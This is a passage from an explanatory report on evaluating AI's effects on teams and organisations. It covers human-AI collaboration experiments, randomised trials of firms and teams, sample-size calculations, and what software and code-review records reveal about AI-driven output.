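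The mixed chains did best, with an average score of 87.8 against 65.3 for Gemini alone. Chains of different people also beat people playing alone. People explored more widely than Gemini, which stayed close to whatever hint it received, even a poor one. Only 37% of Gemini's guesses in a typical game were new words. Mixing Gemini with GPT-5.1 raised the score to 72.8, so combining different kinds of player explains some of the mixed chains' advantage, but not most of it.

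People in the mixed chains scored about the same as people in all-human chains, so the advantage came mainly from the rounds that Gemini played. Gemini did much better when it had human guesses to build on. The main score averaged all ten rounds, but the all-human chains had caught up by the ninth and tenth, so mixing helps a group with a tight deadline but may not help one with plenty of time. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a fast, cheap model from mid-2025, and the instructions did not tell it how to search, so a stronger model with better instructions might need less human help.

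The players did not know that some guesses came from AI. In most organisations people would know, and this can change the result. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe an experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and co-authors in which people played a cooperation game with either a human or a bot. The experiment also varied what people were told about their partner. Bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but the advantage disappeared when people knew they were playing with bots. Yasseri and colleagues conclude that synergy depends on how people divide tasks, rely on the machine and assign responsibility. An evaluator should therefore tell participants whatever the real organisation would tell them, and let them decide how to divide tasks if the organisation would.

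### Team size and the spread of expertise

Laboratory groups work for hours, whereas scientific teams work for years and leave a public record in their papers and patents. In 2007 Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi used 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents to study the growth of teams. The average paper in science and engineering had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Papers by teams were cited 1.7 times as often as papers by single authors in 1955 and 2.1 times as often in 2000.

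In a 2009 paper on the "burden of knowledge", Benjamin Jones argued that as knowledge accumulates, each new researcher has more to learn before reaching the frontier. Researchers can respond by training for longer or specialising more narrowly, and narrow specialists need to work with others. In patent records, Jones found that inventors were becoming older at their first invention, less likely to change fields and more likely to work in teams.

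If AI supplies some of the missing expertise, this trend could slow or reverse. The experiment at Procter & Gamble, where individuals with AI matched pairs without it, is some evidence that it could. The number of people needed to reach a fixed result is therefore a natural measure of what AI changes. A security agency would care about this number because small groups are easier to hide.

Team size is easy to count but can be misleading. An author list may include people who did almost nothing, and it leaves out software agents that did a great deal. The citation advantage of larger teams also doesn't prove that adding people improves a project, since promising projects attract more people, and more authors can promote the result to more colleagues. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026), a review of networks of people and AI, reports that both size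 and diversity help a group up to a point and then hurt it. A team that shrinks after adopting AI may have become more capable per person, or it may have been too large before.

A group's spread of expertise is similarly hard to measure. Suppose a project needs five specialities, and a team has specialists in three and uses AI for the other two. Counting qualifications gives three and counting the subjects in the finished work gives five, but neither count shows that nobody on the team can tell whether the AI's work is right in the other two. In Anthropic's exercise on crop disease, the specialists noticed a drawback that the model had not flagged, which suggests why this matters. An evaluator can ask who could do the work in each speciality and who could check it, and count the two separately.

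### Novelty

Small and large teams also do different kinds of work. In 2019 Wu, Wang and Evans examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software products and found that small teams tended to disrupt their fields with new ideas while large teams tended to develop existing ones. Most of the difference appeared when the same people moved between smaller and larger teams, so it was not mainly a matter of which people or topics each kind of team attracted. Their measure of disruption depends on what later papers cite:

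D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its sources, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the sources. If ten later papers cite only the work, five cite both and five cite only the sources, D is 0.25. A value near 1 means the work has replaced what came before it, and a value near −1 means people treat it as an extension of earlier work.

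The measure is too slow for most evaluations of AI, because citations take years to accumulate. AI could also distort it without changing anyone's ideas. If writing tools lead authors to cite more background papers, more later work will cite both a paper and its sources, and D will fall. Expert ratings are faster, but experts can mistake an unfamiliar phrase for a new idea. Comparing each idea with those from other teams using the same model helps, because the model may suggest the same idea to all of them, even if it is new to each team.

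Hao and co-authors found evidence of narrowing in a study of 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, published in *Nature* in 2026. Scientists who used AI in their research published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But collectively, research that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics, and there was 22% less engagement between scientists. A manager looking at one laboratory would see only the benefits, because the narrowing is visible only across many laboratories.

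The 3.02 figure should not be read as an uplift ratio, because scientists chose whether to use AI, and those who did may already have been more productive or worked in faster-moving fields. "AI" here also covers decades of machine learning, most of it before chatbots. Narrowing is not always bad, since a field may concentrate on a topic because AI has just made it solvable. A research agency would worry about topics that people neglect only because those topics lack the data on which AI works best.

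### Time from idea to tested result

More ideas help a laboratory only if it can test them. For *AI in Science*, published in September 2026, Codreanu and co-authors at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said that it had shrunk. *AI in Science* concludes that the bottleneck moves to later stages, such as testing and checking. The survey recorded scientists' own impressions and had no comparison group, but its results are consistent with the queues at software firms, where faster coding led to slower reviews.

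An evaluator can turn a backlog into a waiting time. When a queue is roughly steady, a standard result called Little's law applies:

average wait = number of ideas waiting / number tested per month

A laboratory with 30 untested ideas that tests 5 a month has an average wait of six months. If AI doubles the backlog to 60 and raises testing to 6 a month, the wait becomes ten months, even though the laboratory is running 20% more tests. While the backlog is still growing, dividing it by the monthly testing rate gives only the time needed to clear the ideas already waiting.

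The time from idea to tested result is a better measure for an organisation than the number of ideas, but it can mislead when the evaluator counts only tested ideas. Suppose a laboratory used to have 6 ideas a month and test 5 of them, usually within eight weeks. With AI it has 15 ideas and tests the 7 that are quickest to test, usually within five weeks. The typical time has fallen by three weeks, but the share of ideas that reach a test has fallen from 83% to 47%. An evaluator who followed every idea from the date it was first written down, including those still waiting, would see both changes.

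A laboratory that tests the best 7 of its 15 ideas may learn more than one that tests 5 of 6, even though it tests a smaller share. That depends on whether its scientists can recognise the best ideas in advance. Their success rate per test would show this, as long as they do not raise it by choosing safe questions. One way to check is to test a few of the rejected ideas at random and see how many work.

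## Running trials that randomise teams and firms

Suppose twenty teams in a company adopt an AI system and finish more projects than twenty teams that don't. The system may have helped, or the best-run teams may have been the first to adopt it. If a lottery decides which teams get the system, the group that gets it can be better run only by chance, and researchers can calculate how large a gap in finished projects chance is likely to produce.

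Anyone designing a trial of teams or firms has to choose whom to randomise, what to give them, what to measure and how long to wait. None of the main trials gets all four choices right.

### Whom to randomise

Suppose two teams each send five designs a week to a shared reviewer, who can approve ten. Team A gets AI and starts sending ten. The reviewer still approves ten a week in order of arrival, so about 6.7 now come from team A and 3.3 from team B. Anyone comparing the two teams would conclude that AI doubles a team's output, but the firm produces only as much as before, because team A's extra approvals used review time that would have gone to team B.

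To avoid this mistake, researchers need to randomise a unit large enough to contain everything the AI affects, which here means both teams and the reviewer. Assigning whole teams, departments or firms at random is called *cluster randomisation*. It suits any setting where people help one another, hand work to one another or compete for the same resource. A registered trial, *AI Agents and Entrepreneurial Performance*, does this on a small scale, randomly assigning whole founder teams to one of two conditions at a short software-building event.

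Cluster randomisation needs many more participants, so researchers often randomise individuals within organisations instead. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this kind with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Within each firm, a lottery decided who got Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's email, document and meeting software. Most firms kept to the lottery for about six months, while Microsoft's software logged how workers spent their time.

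Workers given Copilot by lottery quickly cut their time on email by 1.3 hours a week, from an average of 11.7. For those who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, the estimated reduction was 3.6 hours, or 31%, and they still replied to about as many conversations as before. Time in meetings did not detectably change, even though people used Copilot most in meetings. People also did not take charge of more documents. They became slightly more likely to join meetings late or leave early, which a person can decide to do alone.

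Habits that one person can alter alone therefore changed more than habits that need colleagues to agree. Documents with several authors were a partial exception. They were completed about 42 hours sooner (roughly 14%) when the main author had Copilot, while documents with one author showed no gain. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people may have used Copilot to keep up with their colleagues' edits, which doesn't require anyone else's agreement.

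The design made it hard for anything else to change. Each firm could buy only 300 licences, and the median worker had one close colleague with Copilot. A team can't easily agree to replace a meeting with an AI summary if only two of its members can get the summary. Dillon and colleagues looked for larger effects among workers who had more colleagues with Copilot and found no significant difference, but even in the half of the sample with more access, only 37% of close colleagues had it on average. The trial is good evidence about giving AI to scattered individuals, but finding out what happens when a whole team has it would require randomising teams.

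Averages across firms can also hide opposite changes. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of 56 of the firms, found that as many firms had significant falls in meeting time as had significant rises. Some firms may really have cut meetings while others added them. But chance would also produce equal numbers, about one or two firms in each direction, so the equal numbers alone don't show whether the changes were real.

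### What to give each group

The trial at Procter & Gamble is the best model of a *two-by-two design*, in which researchers vary two things at once. Between May and July 2024, the trial's researchers assigned 791 professionals to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side, as the company's early-stage teams do. Everyone spent a day in an online workshop developing an idea for a real problem in their business unit. Outside experts scored the quality of each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing which condition it came from.

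| Condition | Proposals | Quality, compared with one person without AI (standard deviations) | Share of proposals in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | 154 | 0 | 5.8% |
| A pair without AI | 115 | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| A pair with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 15.0% |

With four conditions, an evaluator can separate the effect of a colleague from the effect of AI. Without AI, a colleague added 0.24 standard deviations (about 6% of the score). AI added 0.37 for people working alone and 0.15 for pairs, though the gain for pairs could easily be chance (p = 0.24). Most trials don't include pairs, so they would have measured only the 0.37. *The Cybernetic Teammate* suggests, as a rough interpretation, that about 40% of the solo gain comes from help that pairs also get, and the other 60% from AI doing what a colleague would have done.

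That reading is plausible but shaky, because it depends on AI helping pairs less than it helps individuals. The two gains differ by about 0.23, with a margin of error of about 0.34 either way for groups of this size. Detecting a difference of a given size between the two gains takes twice as many proposals in each condition as detecting a gain of that size for individuals. A trial mainly about how AI changes the value of teamwork should plan for the larger number of proposals.

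The best-known finding, that individuals with AI matched pairs without it, also has a wide margin of error. The individuals scored 0.13 higher, but if scores were about equally spread in every condition, the true difference could be anywhere from 0.11 in favour of the pairs to 0.37 in favour of the individuals. That range may be narrow enough for a company deciding whether to stop pairing people. Researchers who want to show that two arrangements are equally good should state in advance how large a difference they would still count as equal.

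About 15% of proposals from pairs with AI reached the top tenth, against 7.7% for individuals with AI. But a pair uses two people, and two individuals working separately with AI (a nominal group) would have a 14.8% chance of producing at least one top-tenth proposal (1 − 0.923²) if their results were independent. Pairing would then have almost no advantage for a company that can tell which proposal is better. People working with AI were worse at choosing. They picked the best of their own five ideas about 37% of the time, compared with about 50% for pairs without AI.

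Several details of the trial are worth copying. Participants did not know other conditions existed, so nobody felt deprived. Prizes went to the best proposals within each condition, so people without AI weren't competing against people with it. Everyone had the same refresher on the company's methods. The groups with AI also had an hour's training in prompting it, so the treatment was the tool plus the training. The recommended prompts probably mattered little, since only 38% of participants used them and the rest did equally well.

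The findings cover pairs of people who mostly did not know each other and worked remotely for one day. Larger teams have more links to maintain and more skills to share, so AI could help them more than it helps pairs, or less. Nobody built the proposed products. The judges rated proposals made with AI as more novel and more likely to have an impact, but not as more feasible, and a company learns whether a novel idea is good only after trying to make and sell it. The AI was GPT-4 or, in July, GPT-4o, both far behind current models.

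A trial can also give AI to everyone and vary something else. Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) did this in *Mapping AI into Production*, where they randomised 515 start-ups. All the start-ups received credits for AI services, access to the best models and technical training, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. The treatment group also studied cases of companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the comparison group attended workshops on general business practice.

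Firms that studied the cases found 44% more uses for AI than the comparison group, mainly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They also sought 39.5% less outside investment, while their demand for staff did not change. These figures measure the value of knowing where to use AI. The effect of having AI at all could be much larger.

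This result is uncomfortable for safety evaluators because a few workshops made a large difference between firms with the same tools. As with individuals, a trial that gives groups a model without advice may understate what a better-prepared group could achieve.

### What to count

An organisation's output has to be measured per unit of something, such as per worker or per team, and the choice of unit can reverse the result. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) randomly paired people with either another person or an AI agent and asked them to create as many good advertisements promoting a think tank's annual report as they could in 40 minutes. The agent ran on GPT-4o and could chat, edit text and choose or generate images in the same workspace as the person, but it couldn't submit the finished work. The analysis covers 2,234 people, who were randomised individually.

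| | Two people | One person and an AI agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements per person | 3.9 | 5.8 | +50% |
| Advertisements per team | 7.6 | 5.8 | −24% |

The 50% gain matters to a manager who pays by the hour, but one who needs as many advertisements as possible from a fixed number of teams would be worse off replacing people with agents. Part of the difference comes from the trial's rules. When two people worked together, both had to confirm each submission, but a person working with an agent could submit alone. The trial therefore partly measured the effect of requiring sign-off, which is realistic for firms where colleagues approve one another's work.

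No one in the trial worked alone, so it can't show how much the agent added to a person's output. The agent raised output by about 45% if someone alone could have made four advertisements in 40 minutes, but contributed nothing if they could have made six. In the second case, the trial shows only that two people slow each other down. Ju and Aral acknowledge this gap, which the two-by-two design at Procter & Gamble avoids.

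Ju and Aral went further than most researchers in measuring what the work achieved. They first asked 1,168 people to rate the advertisements on a seven-point scale. Advertisements from teams with an agent scored 0.32 points higher for text and 0.14 points lower for images. They then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where users saw them 4.9 million times and clicked 7,546 times. They detected no difference between the two kinds of team in the share of viewers who clicked, the cost of each click or the time people spent reading the report.

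Ju and Aral think the better text and the worse images partly cancelled out, but the evidence for this is weak. They estimate that better text raised the click rate by only about 1%, and the link between images and clicks was not significant. A simpler explanation is that differences raters notice when asked to look closely matter little to someone scrolling past. Raters asked how likely they were to click also saw no difference between the two kinds of team. An evaluator who can collect only ratings should therefore ask about the result the organisation wants as well as the qualities of the work.

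Revenue and profit are natural outcomes to measure in a trial of firms, but their averages can mislead. Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran a trial with small-business owners in Kenya, reported in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. They randomised entrepreneurs, which for businesses this small is nearly the same as randomising firms. Some received an AI adviser based on GPT-4 through WhatsApp, and others received a standard business guide. The AI adviser had no average effect on business performance. But owners whose businesses were already doing well gained roughly 15% to 20%, depending on the version of the paper, while those who were struggling did about 8% to 10% worse.

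If half of the businesses gain 15% and half lose 8%, the average gain is 3.5%, which a trial of ordinary size would miss. The adviser gave owners in both groups the same sort of help, so the results probably differed because of what the owners asked and how well they could judge the answers. Researchers should therefore record how well each organisation was doing before the trial and specify in advance which kinds of organisation they will compare. Searching for differences afterwards will usually turn up a few that are due only to chance.

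Start-up revenue poses a different problem, because a few firms earn most of it. Suppose a trial has 250 start-ups in each group, and both groups average $4,000 in revenue per firm. One extra sale of $900,000 would raise one group's average to $7,600, 1.9 times the other's. In the real trial, revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of firms. This may be a real effect of AI, as *Mapping AI into Production* argues, but it also means that relatively few firms determine the size of the measured effect.

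Researchers can limit the influence of extreme firms by capping the highest values. Kim, Kim and Koning (2025), in *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*, included this step in their trial registration. The registration also lists the main outcomes they chose in advance: the number of uses found for AI, whether the firm was still operating six months later, and an index of progress. The index counts whether a firm has launched a product, found customers, earned revenue and raised investment. Revenue in dollars was a secondary outcome, so the revenue figure deserves more caution than the 44% increase in uses, which was a main outcome.

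The five trials differ in what they randomised, which limits what each one can say about organisations.

| Trial | Unit of randomisation | What the treatment group got | Main things counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procter & Gamble | Person, with pairs then formed by lot | A chatbot and an hour's training | Rated quality of one proposal per person or pair |
| Ju and Aral | Person | An AI agent instead of a human partner | Advertisements, ratings and clicks |
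| Copilot | Worker within a firm | A Copilot licence | Hours on email, meetings and documents |
| Kenyan entrepreneurs | Entrepreneur | An AI adviser | Revenue and profit |
| Start-ups | Firm | Case studies on where to use AI | Uses of AI, progress and survival |

Only the start-up trial randomised firms that could have many staff and measured the whole firm. The other trials show how AI changes one part of an organisation, or an organisation of one or two people.

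### How long to wait

A trial can be too short for an organisation to adapt. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used 2017 and 2021 census data on American manufacturers and found that industrial AI first reduced productivity and profits, with gains coming later. Economists call this pattern a J-curve, after its shape on a graph. Unfinished goods piled up while firms changed their production processes, and older firms lost the most. These AI systems predated modern chatbots and were often adopted alongside new robots, so the initial decline may be shorter with a language model. Adopting one can still require new job descriptions, approval rules and ways of checking work.

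Suppose a firm's output falls by 5% for the first three months after it adopts AI and then settles 15% above its old level. A ten-week trial would show a 5% fall, and a six-month trial would show an average gain of 5%. Both figures would be accurate for their periods, but a reader who wanted to know the lasting effect would need the results from the last three months of the longer trial alone.

Enthusiasm can distort early results in the opposite direction. In the Copilot trial, 55% of workers used the assistant in a given week when they first got it, partly because some firms ran training sessions. By the last two months, this had settled at around 37%. Workers saved time on email from the first month until the end of the trial, so novelty doesn't explain the saving. Attendance at large meetings rose only at the start, probably because the training sessions were large meetings.

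A trial should last at least as long as the period in the claim it tests. If the claim is that an organisation can reach a result within six months, a one-day workshop can test only part of it. Researchers should also report results month by month. If the effect is still growing at the end, the trial stopped too early, and if it is shrinking, that suggests part of it was due to novelty. The start-up programme lasted about ten weeks, which is long enough to win a first customer but too short to show whether the firm will keep its lead. The planned check on survival after six months is a way to learn more with little extra work.

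### How many teams a trial needs

Researchers usually plan for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of reporting one that isn't there. For individuals, the number of people in each group (or *arm*) of the trial is then:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the smallest effect worth detecting, in standard deviations. If d is 0.3, each arm needs about 175 people. Halving d to 0.15 would quadruple this to about 700. AI's benefit to pairs at Procter & Gamble was about 0.15 standard deviations, so a trial would need about 700 pairs in each arm to detect it reliably. The company's trial had 115 pairs without AI and 126 with it.

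When the lottery assigns whole teams, the formula gives too low a number. People on the same team share a manager, tools and habits, so the tenth person on a team tells a researcher less than the first person on another team would. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between teams. For teams of m people, researchers multiply the sample by the *design effect*:

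design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With teams of ten and ρ at 0.2, the multiplier is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. This raises the required sample in each arm from 175 people to about 490, or 49 teams.

| People per team | Intraclass correlation | Multiplier | People per arm | Teams per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 250 | 26 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 490 | 49 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 960 | 96 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 10.8 | 1,900 | 38 |

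Larger teams are a poor substitute for more teams. With ρ at 0.2, increasing team size from ten people to fifty reduces the number of teams needed in each arm by only 11, while nearly quadrupling the number of people. However large the teams are, a trial needs at least about 35 of them in each arm. The Copilot researchers therefore had good reason to randomise workers rather than firms. Their 66 firms had an average of 108 workers each in the trial. If they had randomised firms, even a small ρ of 0.05 would have given a multiplier of 6.35, and their 7,137 workers would have provided only as much precision as about 1,100 workers randomised individually.

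The calculation so far assumes that the researcher scores each person. If each team instead produces a single result, such as one design or one finished project, a team of ten yields one observation. Detecting an effect of 0.3 then takes 175 teams in each arm, or 3,500 people in all for teams of ten. The number of teams rises from 49 to 175 partly because 0.3 now refers to the spread between teams. Averages over ten people vary less than individual scores, so the earlier effect, 0.3 of the spread between individuals, equals 0.57 of the spread between team averages and is easier to detect.

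When the claim concerns a chance of success, p with AI and q without, an approximate formula is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

If success is rare, at 5% without AI and 10% with it, this gives about 432 teams in each arm (435 with a slightly more exact version). With ten people per team, that is 8,700 people. At the roughly $12,400 per participant that Active Site spent on its laboratory trial, the trial would cost over $100 million. This problem is likely to be worst in trials on dangerous tasks, where unaided success is supposed to be rare. By contrast, testing the county archive's claim of 70% against 20% would take only about 15 archives in each arm.

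Measuring each team's output before the trial is an easier way to gain precision than recruiting more teams. If teams' earlier and later output have a correlation of r, adjusting for the earlier output multiplies the required sample by 1 − r². With r at 0.7, the required sample falls from 175 teams to about 90. Researchers can also gain precision by sorting similar organisations into blocks and randomising within each block. In the start-up trial, firms were grouped by continent, commercial progress and how many uses for AI they already had, so that one arm couldn't end up with most of the established firms.

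### How trials go wrong

Several problems can spoil a trial even when the random assignment is fair and the sample is large. Researchers can find signs of most of these problems if they plan to keep the right records.

| Problem | Sign in the data |
|---|---|
| People in the comparison group use AI anyway | Usage logs, expense claims or surveys show AI in both groups |
| Effects spread between teams | Comparison teams that work closely with treated teams change more than distant ones |
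| Novelty | Use and effects peak in the first weeks and then fall |
| Too little time to reorganise | Individual tasks change but shared ones don't, or the effect is still growing at the end |
| A new model arrives during the trial | Results jump on the date of release |
| Teams drop out at different rates | One group finishes with noticeably fewer teams than it started with |

The most common difficulty now is that comparison groups also use AI. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026), a paper on methods for studying firms, states flatly that generative AI has no untreated control group. Even in the Copilot trial, which ran when the product was new, some workers in the comparison group obtained licences, and everyone could use ChatGPT.

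The measured effect shrinks when some treated teams don't use the AI and some comparison teams do. Suppose AI raises a team's output by 0.3 standard deviations, and 90% of treated teams and 30% of comparison teams use it. The lottery has changed the behaviour of only 60% of teams, so the difference between the groups is 0.18, and the trial needs about 485 teams in each arm instead of 175. Dividing 0.18 by 0.6 recovers the effect on the teams whose behaviour the lottery changed. This kind of correction raised Dillon and colleagues' estimate of the time saved on email from 1.3 hours to 3.6. The correction doesn't restore the lost precision, and it gives the wrong answer if comparison teams benefit from their neighbours' AI without using it themselves.

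Blocking AI for the comparison group would solve the problem, but few firms would agree to it and many employees would get around it. It may be better to vary what people get on top of their existing tools, as METR did by comparing two models. A trial could also give some firms a larger computing budget or the start-up trial's lessons on where to use AI. If a threshold uses the AI of 2023 as its baseline, such a trial can measure only the latest part of the gain.

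When effects spread between teams, the simplest remedy is to randomise larger units, such as sites or whole firms. Researchers who want to measure the spread can randomise in two stages. They first assign each firm to give AI to none, half or all of its teams, then randomly pick which teams get it in the firms assigned to half. Any difference between the teams without AI in those firms and teams in firms with no AI must then come from the neighbouring teams' use of AI. In the shared reviewer example, the teams without AI would do visibly worse in the mixed firms than in the firms with no AI, and the evaluator would know that the treated teams had gained partly at their expense.

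A new model can arrive during any trial that lasts more than a few weeks. At Procter & Gamble, participants in the July workshop had GPT-4o, while earlier ones had GPT-4. Each session included all four conditions, so the change of model couldn't be mistaken for an effect of AI. The results were also consistent across sessions. Researchers can instead keep one version of the model throughout, which gives a clearer result, but the model may be out of date by the time they publish. Ju and Aral collected their advertisements in October 2024 and dated the latest version of their paper October 2026. Someone using it to judge current agents has to guess how two years of progress would change the result.

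Dropouts do more damage in a trial of teams than in one of individuals, because one person's absence can ruin a whole team's result. Ju and Aral excluded 83 sessions, 14% of those that paired two people, because one partner left or ran out of time. An AI agent never leaves, so the exclusions affected only human pairs and removed from the results a real drawback of depending on a colleague. At Procter & Gamble, if one member of a pair didn't turn up, the organisers reassigned the other to work alone. Both choices are reasonable for studying teamwork between people who are present. An evaluator who wants to know what an organisation would achieve should also analyse every team in the group to which it was randomly assigned, and count unfinished projects as failures.

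### Staggered roll-out and scoring by stage

A staggered roll-out makes trials easier for firms to accept. Suppose a company wants all 60 of its teams to have a new AI system within nine months. A lottery picks 20 teams to start at once, 20 after three months and 20 after six. Teams still waiting are the comparison group. Since every team will get the system, managers have less reason to refuse the trial and waiting teams have less reason to obtain the system on their own. The company also learns how the effect changes over time, because the first teams will have used the system for six months before the last ones start.

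In a staggered trial, a team that started early is a bad comparison for one that starts later. Suppose output rises by two points for every month that a team has the system. In the fourth month, the teams that have just started gain two points, but so do the teams that started first. Comparing the two groups would suggest that the system does nothing. Researchers should compare new starters only with teams that are still waiting, in the same month. Once the last teams have started, nobody is waiting, so the trial can't measure effects that take longer than the roll-out to appear.

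Scoring by stage gives the largest reduction in the number of teams a trial needs when success is rare. Suppose a team must pass five stages to finish a project. Without AI, a team has a 55% chance of passing each stage it reaches, and so about a 5% chance of finishing. AI raises the chance of passing each stage to 63.1% and the chance of finishing to 10%.

| What the evaluator scores | Teams needed per arm |
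|---|---|
| Whether the team finishes | 435 |
| How many stages it passes before it fails | 260 |
| How many of the five stages it passes, with a fresh start at each | 115 |

In the last row, a team that fails a stage receives a correct version of that stage's output, so it can still attempt the next one. This produces five results from every team and shows which stages AI helps with. The figure of 115 assumes that success at one stage is independent of success at the next. Real teams are consistently good or bad, so the true number would be higher, though probably still well below 435.

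Giving teams a fresh start with correct materials at each stage hides what happens when a team passes on work that is subtly wrong. A faulty sample that everyone believes to be good may ruin a project three stages later. One compromise is to score most teams stage by stage and let a smaller number attempt the whole project without help. If the smaller group finishes much less often than the stage results predict, passing work between stages is causing failures that the stage scores don't capture.

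## Reading an organisation's own records when no trial is possible

Most organisations gave AI to their staff without assigning it at random, and it is too late to run a trial of its introduction. But many have years of dated records from before and after, which an evaluator can use to find where in the work a gain appears and where it fades. Showing that AI caused the gain is harder, because the people and firms that took up AI early differ from the rest.

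### Following work from effort to use

The evaluator needs a count for every stage. The county archive could count hours worked, captions drafted, captions checked, photographs published and visits to the website. Software development produces especially clear records. A developer saves a set of changes as a *commit*, then submits one or more commits as a *pull request*, a request for colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the product. The team occasionally packages the product as a numbered *release*, which people may or may not download.

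*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. It estimated how much each count had risen 21 to 30 weeks after developers adopted one of three generations of AI tools.

| What the records count | Autocomplete | Agents that a developer supervises | Agents that work unattended |
|---|---|---|---|
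| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not reported |

Adding across the rows gives the study's best-known figures of 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases. These sums combine different developers in different years. They also count unattended agents' commits but not any releases those commits led to. Without those agents, the gap is still large, at about 145% more commits against 30% more releases.

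The figures are averages of each developer's percentage change, which can differ from the change in an organisation's total output. If one developer goes from 1 commit to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but total output rises by only 11%. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active, so a firm's total would probably rise by much less than 109%.

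Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a CES function like the one Kwa used. If output at one stage is multiplied by A, output at the next is multiplied by:

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly a stage depends on what the previous stage supplies, and σ measures how easily that supply can replace people's effort. The autocomplete results fit best with θ at 0.75 and σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Given 3.28 times as many lines of code, the formula predicts 54% more files and, four stages later, 9% more releases. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9% if people did the later stages as before. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, so the agents probably help with later stages too.

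This account is plausible, but the model has two adjustable numbers and only five results to match. AI code is also wordy, which inflates the first row. The last row may be too low, because a release with twice as many new features still counts as one release.

The final stage is whether people use the software. The number of new iPhone and iPad apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before spring 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and downloads of new Android apps and Chrome extensions did not rise either. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most of the extra apps are not reaching users.

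That conclusion is a little too strong. The share of apps with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, but the number of such apps would still have risen if the total grew by more than half. The total had at least doubled by April 2026, so more apps may be finding a small audience while total use stays flat. People have limited time for apps, so flat use doesn't prove that the new ones are worse. The study also leaves out software that firms write for themselves, which never reaches an app store.

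### What happened to review

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests per person within a year. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. The company reached its target in the tenth month.

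Total pull requests grew even more, to 3.1 times their old level, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only 50%. Each reviewer's load doubled, and the company used automated reviewers to make up the shortfall in reviewing.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

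Because the total number of changes tripled, the shares alone don't show how the counts changed. The number of changes that a human reviewer commented on rose by about two-thirds (0.21 × 3.1 ÷ 0.39), while the number that no other person reviewed rose roughly ninefold (0.32 × 3.1 ÷ 0.11).

The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise, which is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is weak evidence that quality held up, because developers revert a change only after somebody notices a fault, and people who review less may notice fewer faults. He and colleagues had no records of service failures or of how hard the new code was to maintain, and an evaluator should ask for both.

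*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found that people typically reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for much of the unreviewed AI code.

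### Comparing adopters with non-adopters

The factor of 2.09 compares the company with its own past, so it includes everything else that changed in the meantime. A better method is to compare people who adopted AI with people who didn't, before and after. Suppose the records show these monthly pull requests per developer:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 20 | 30 | +10 |
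| Non-adopters | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| Gap between them | 10 | 18 | +8 |

*Difference in differences* subtracts the other group's gain of 2 pull requests from the adopters' gain of 10, and so estimates AI's effect as 8. Comparing adopters only with their own past would include the 2 that both groups gained. Comparing the two groups only afterwards would give 18, because adopters were already ahead by 10.

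This is correct only if adopters would also have gained 2 without AI, an assumption economists call parallel trends. If both groups would instead have improved by 20% without AI, adopters would have reached 24 without it, and AI added only 6. When the groups start far apart, researchers should decide in advance which assumption is more reasonable.

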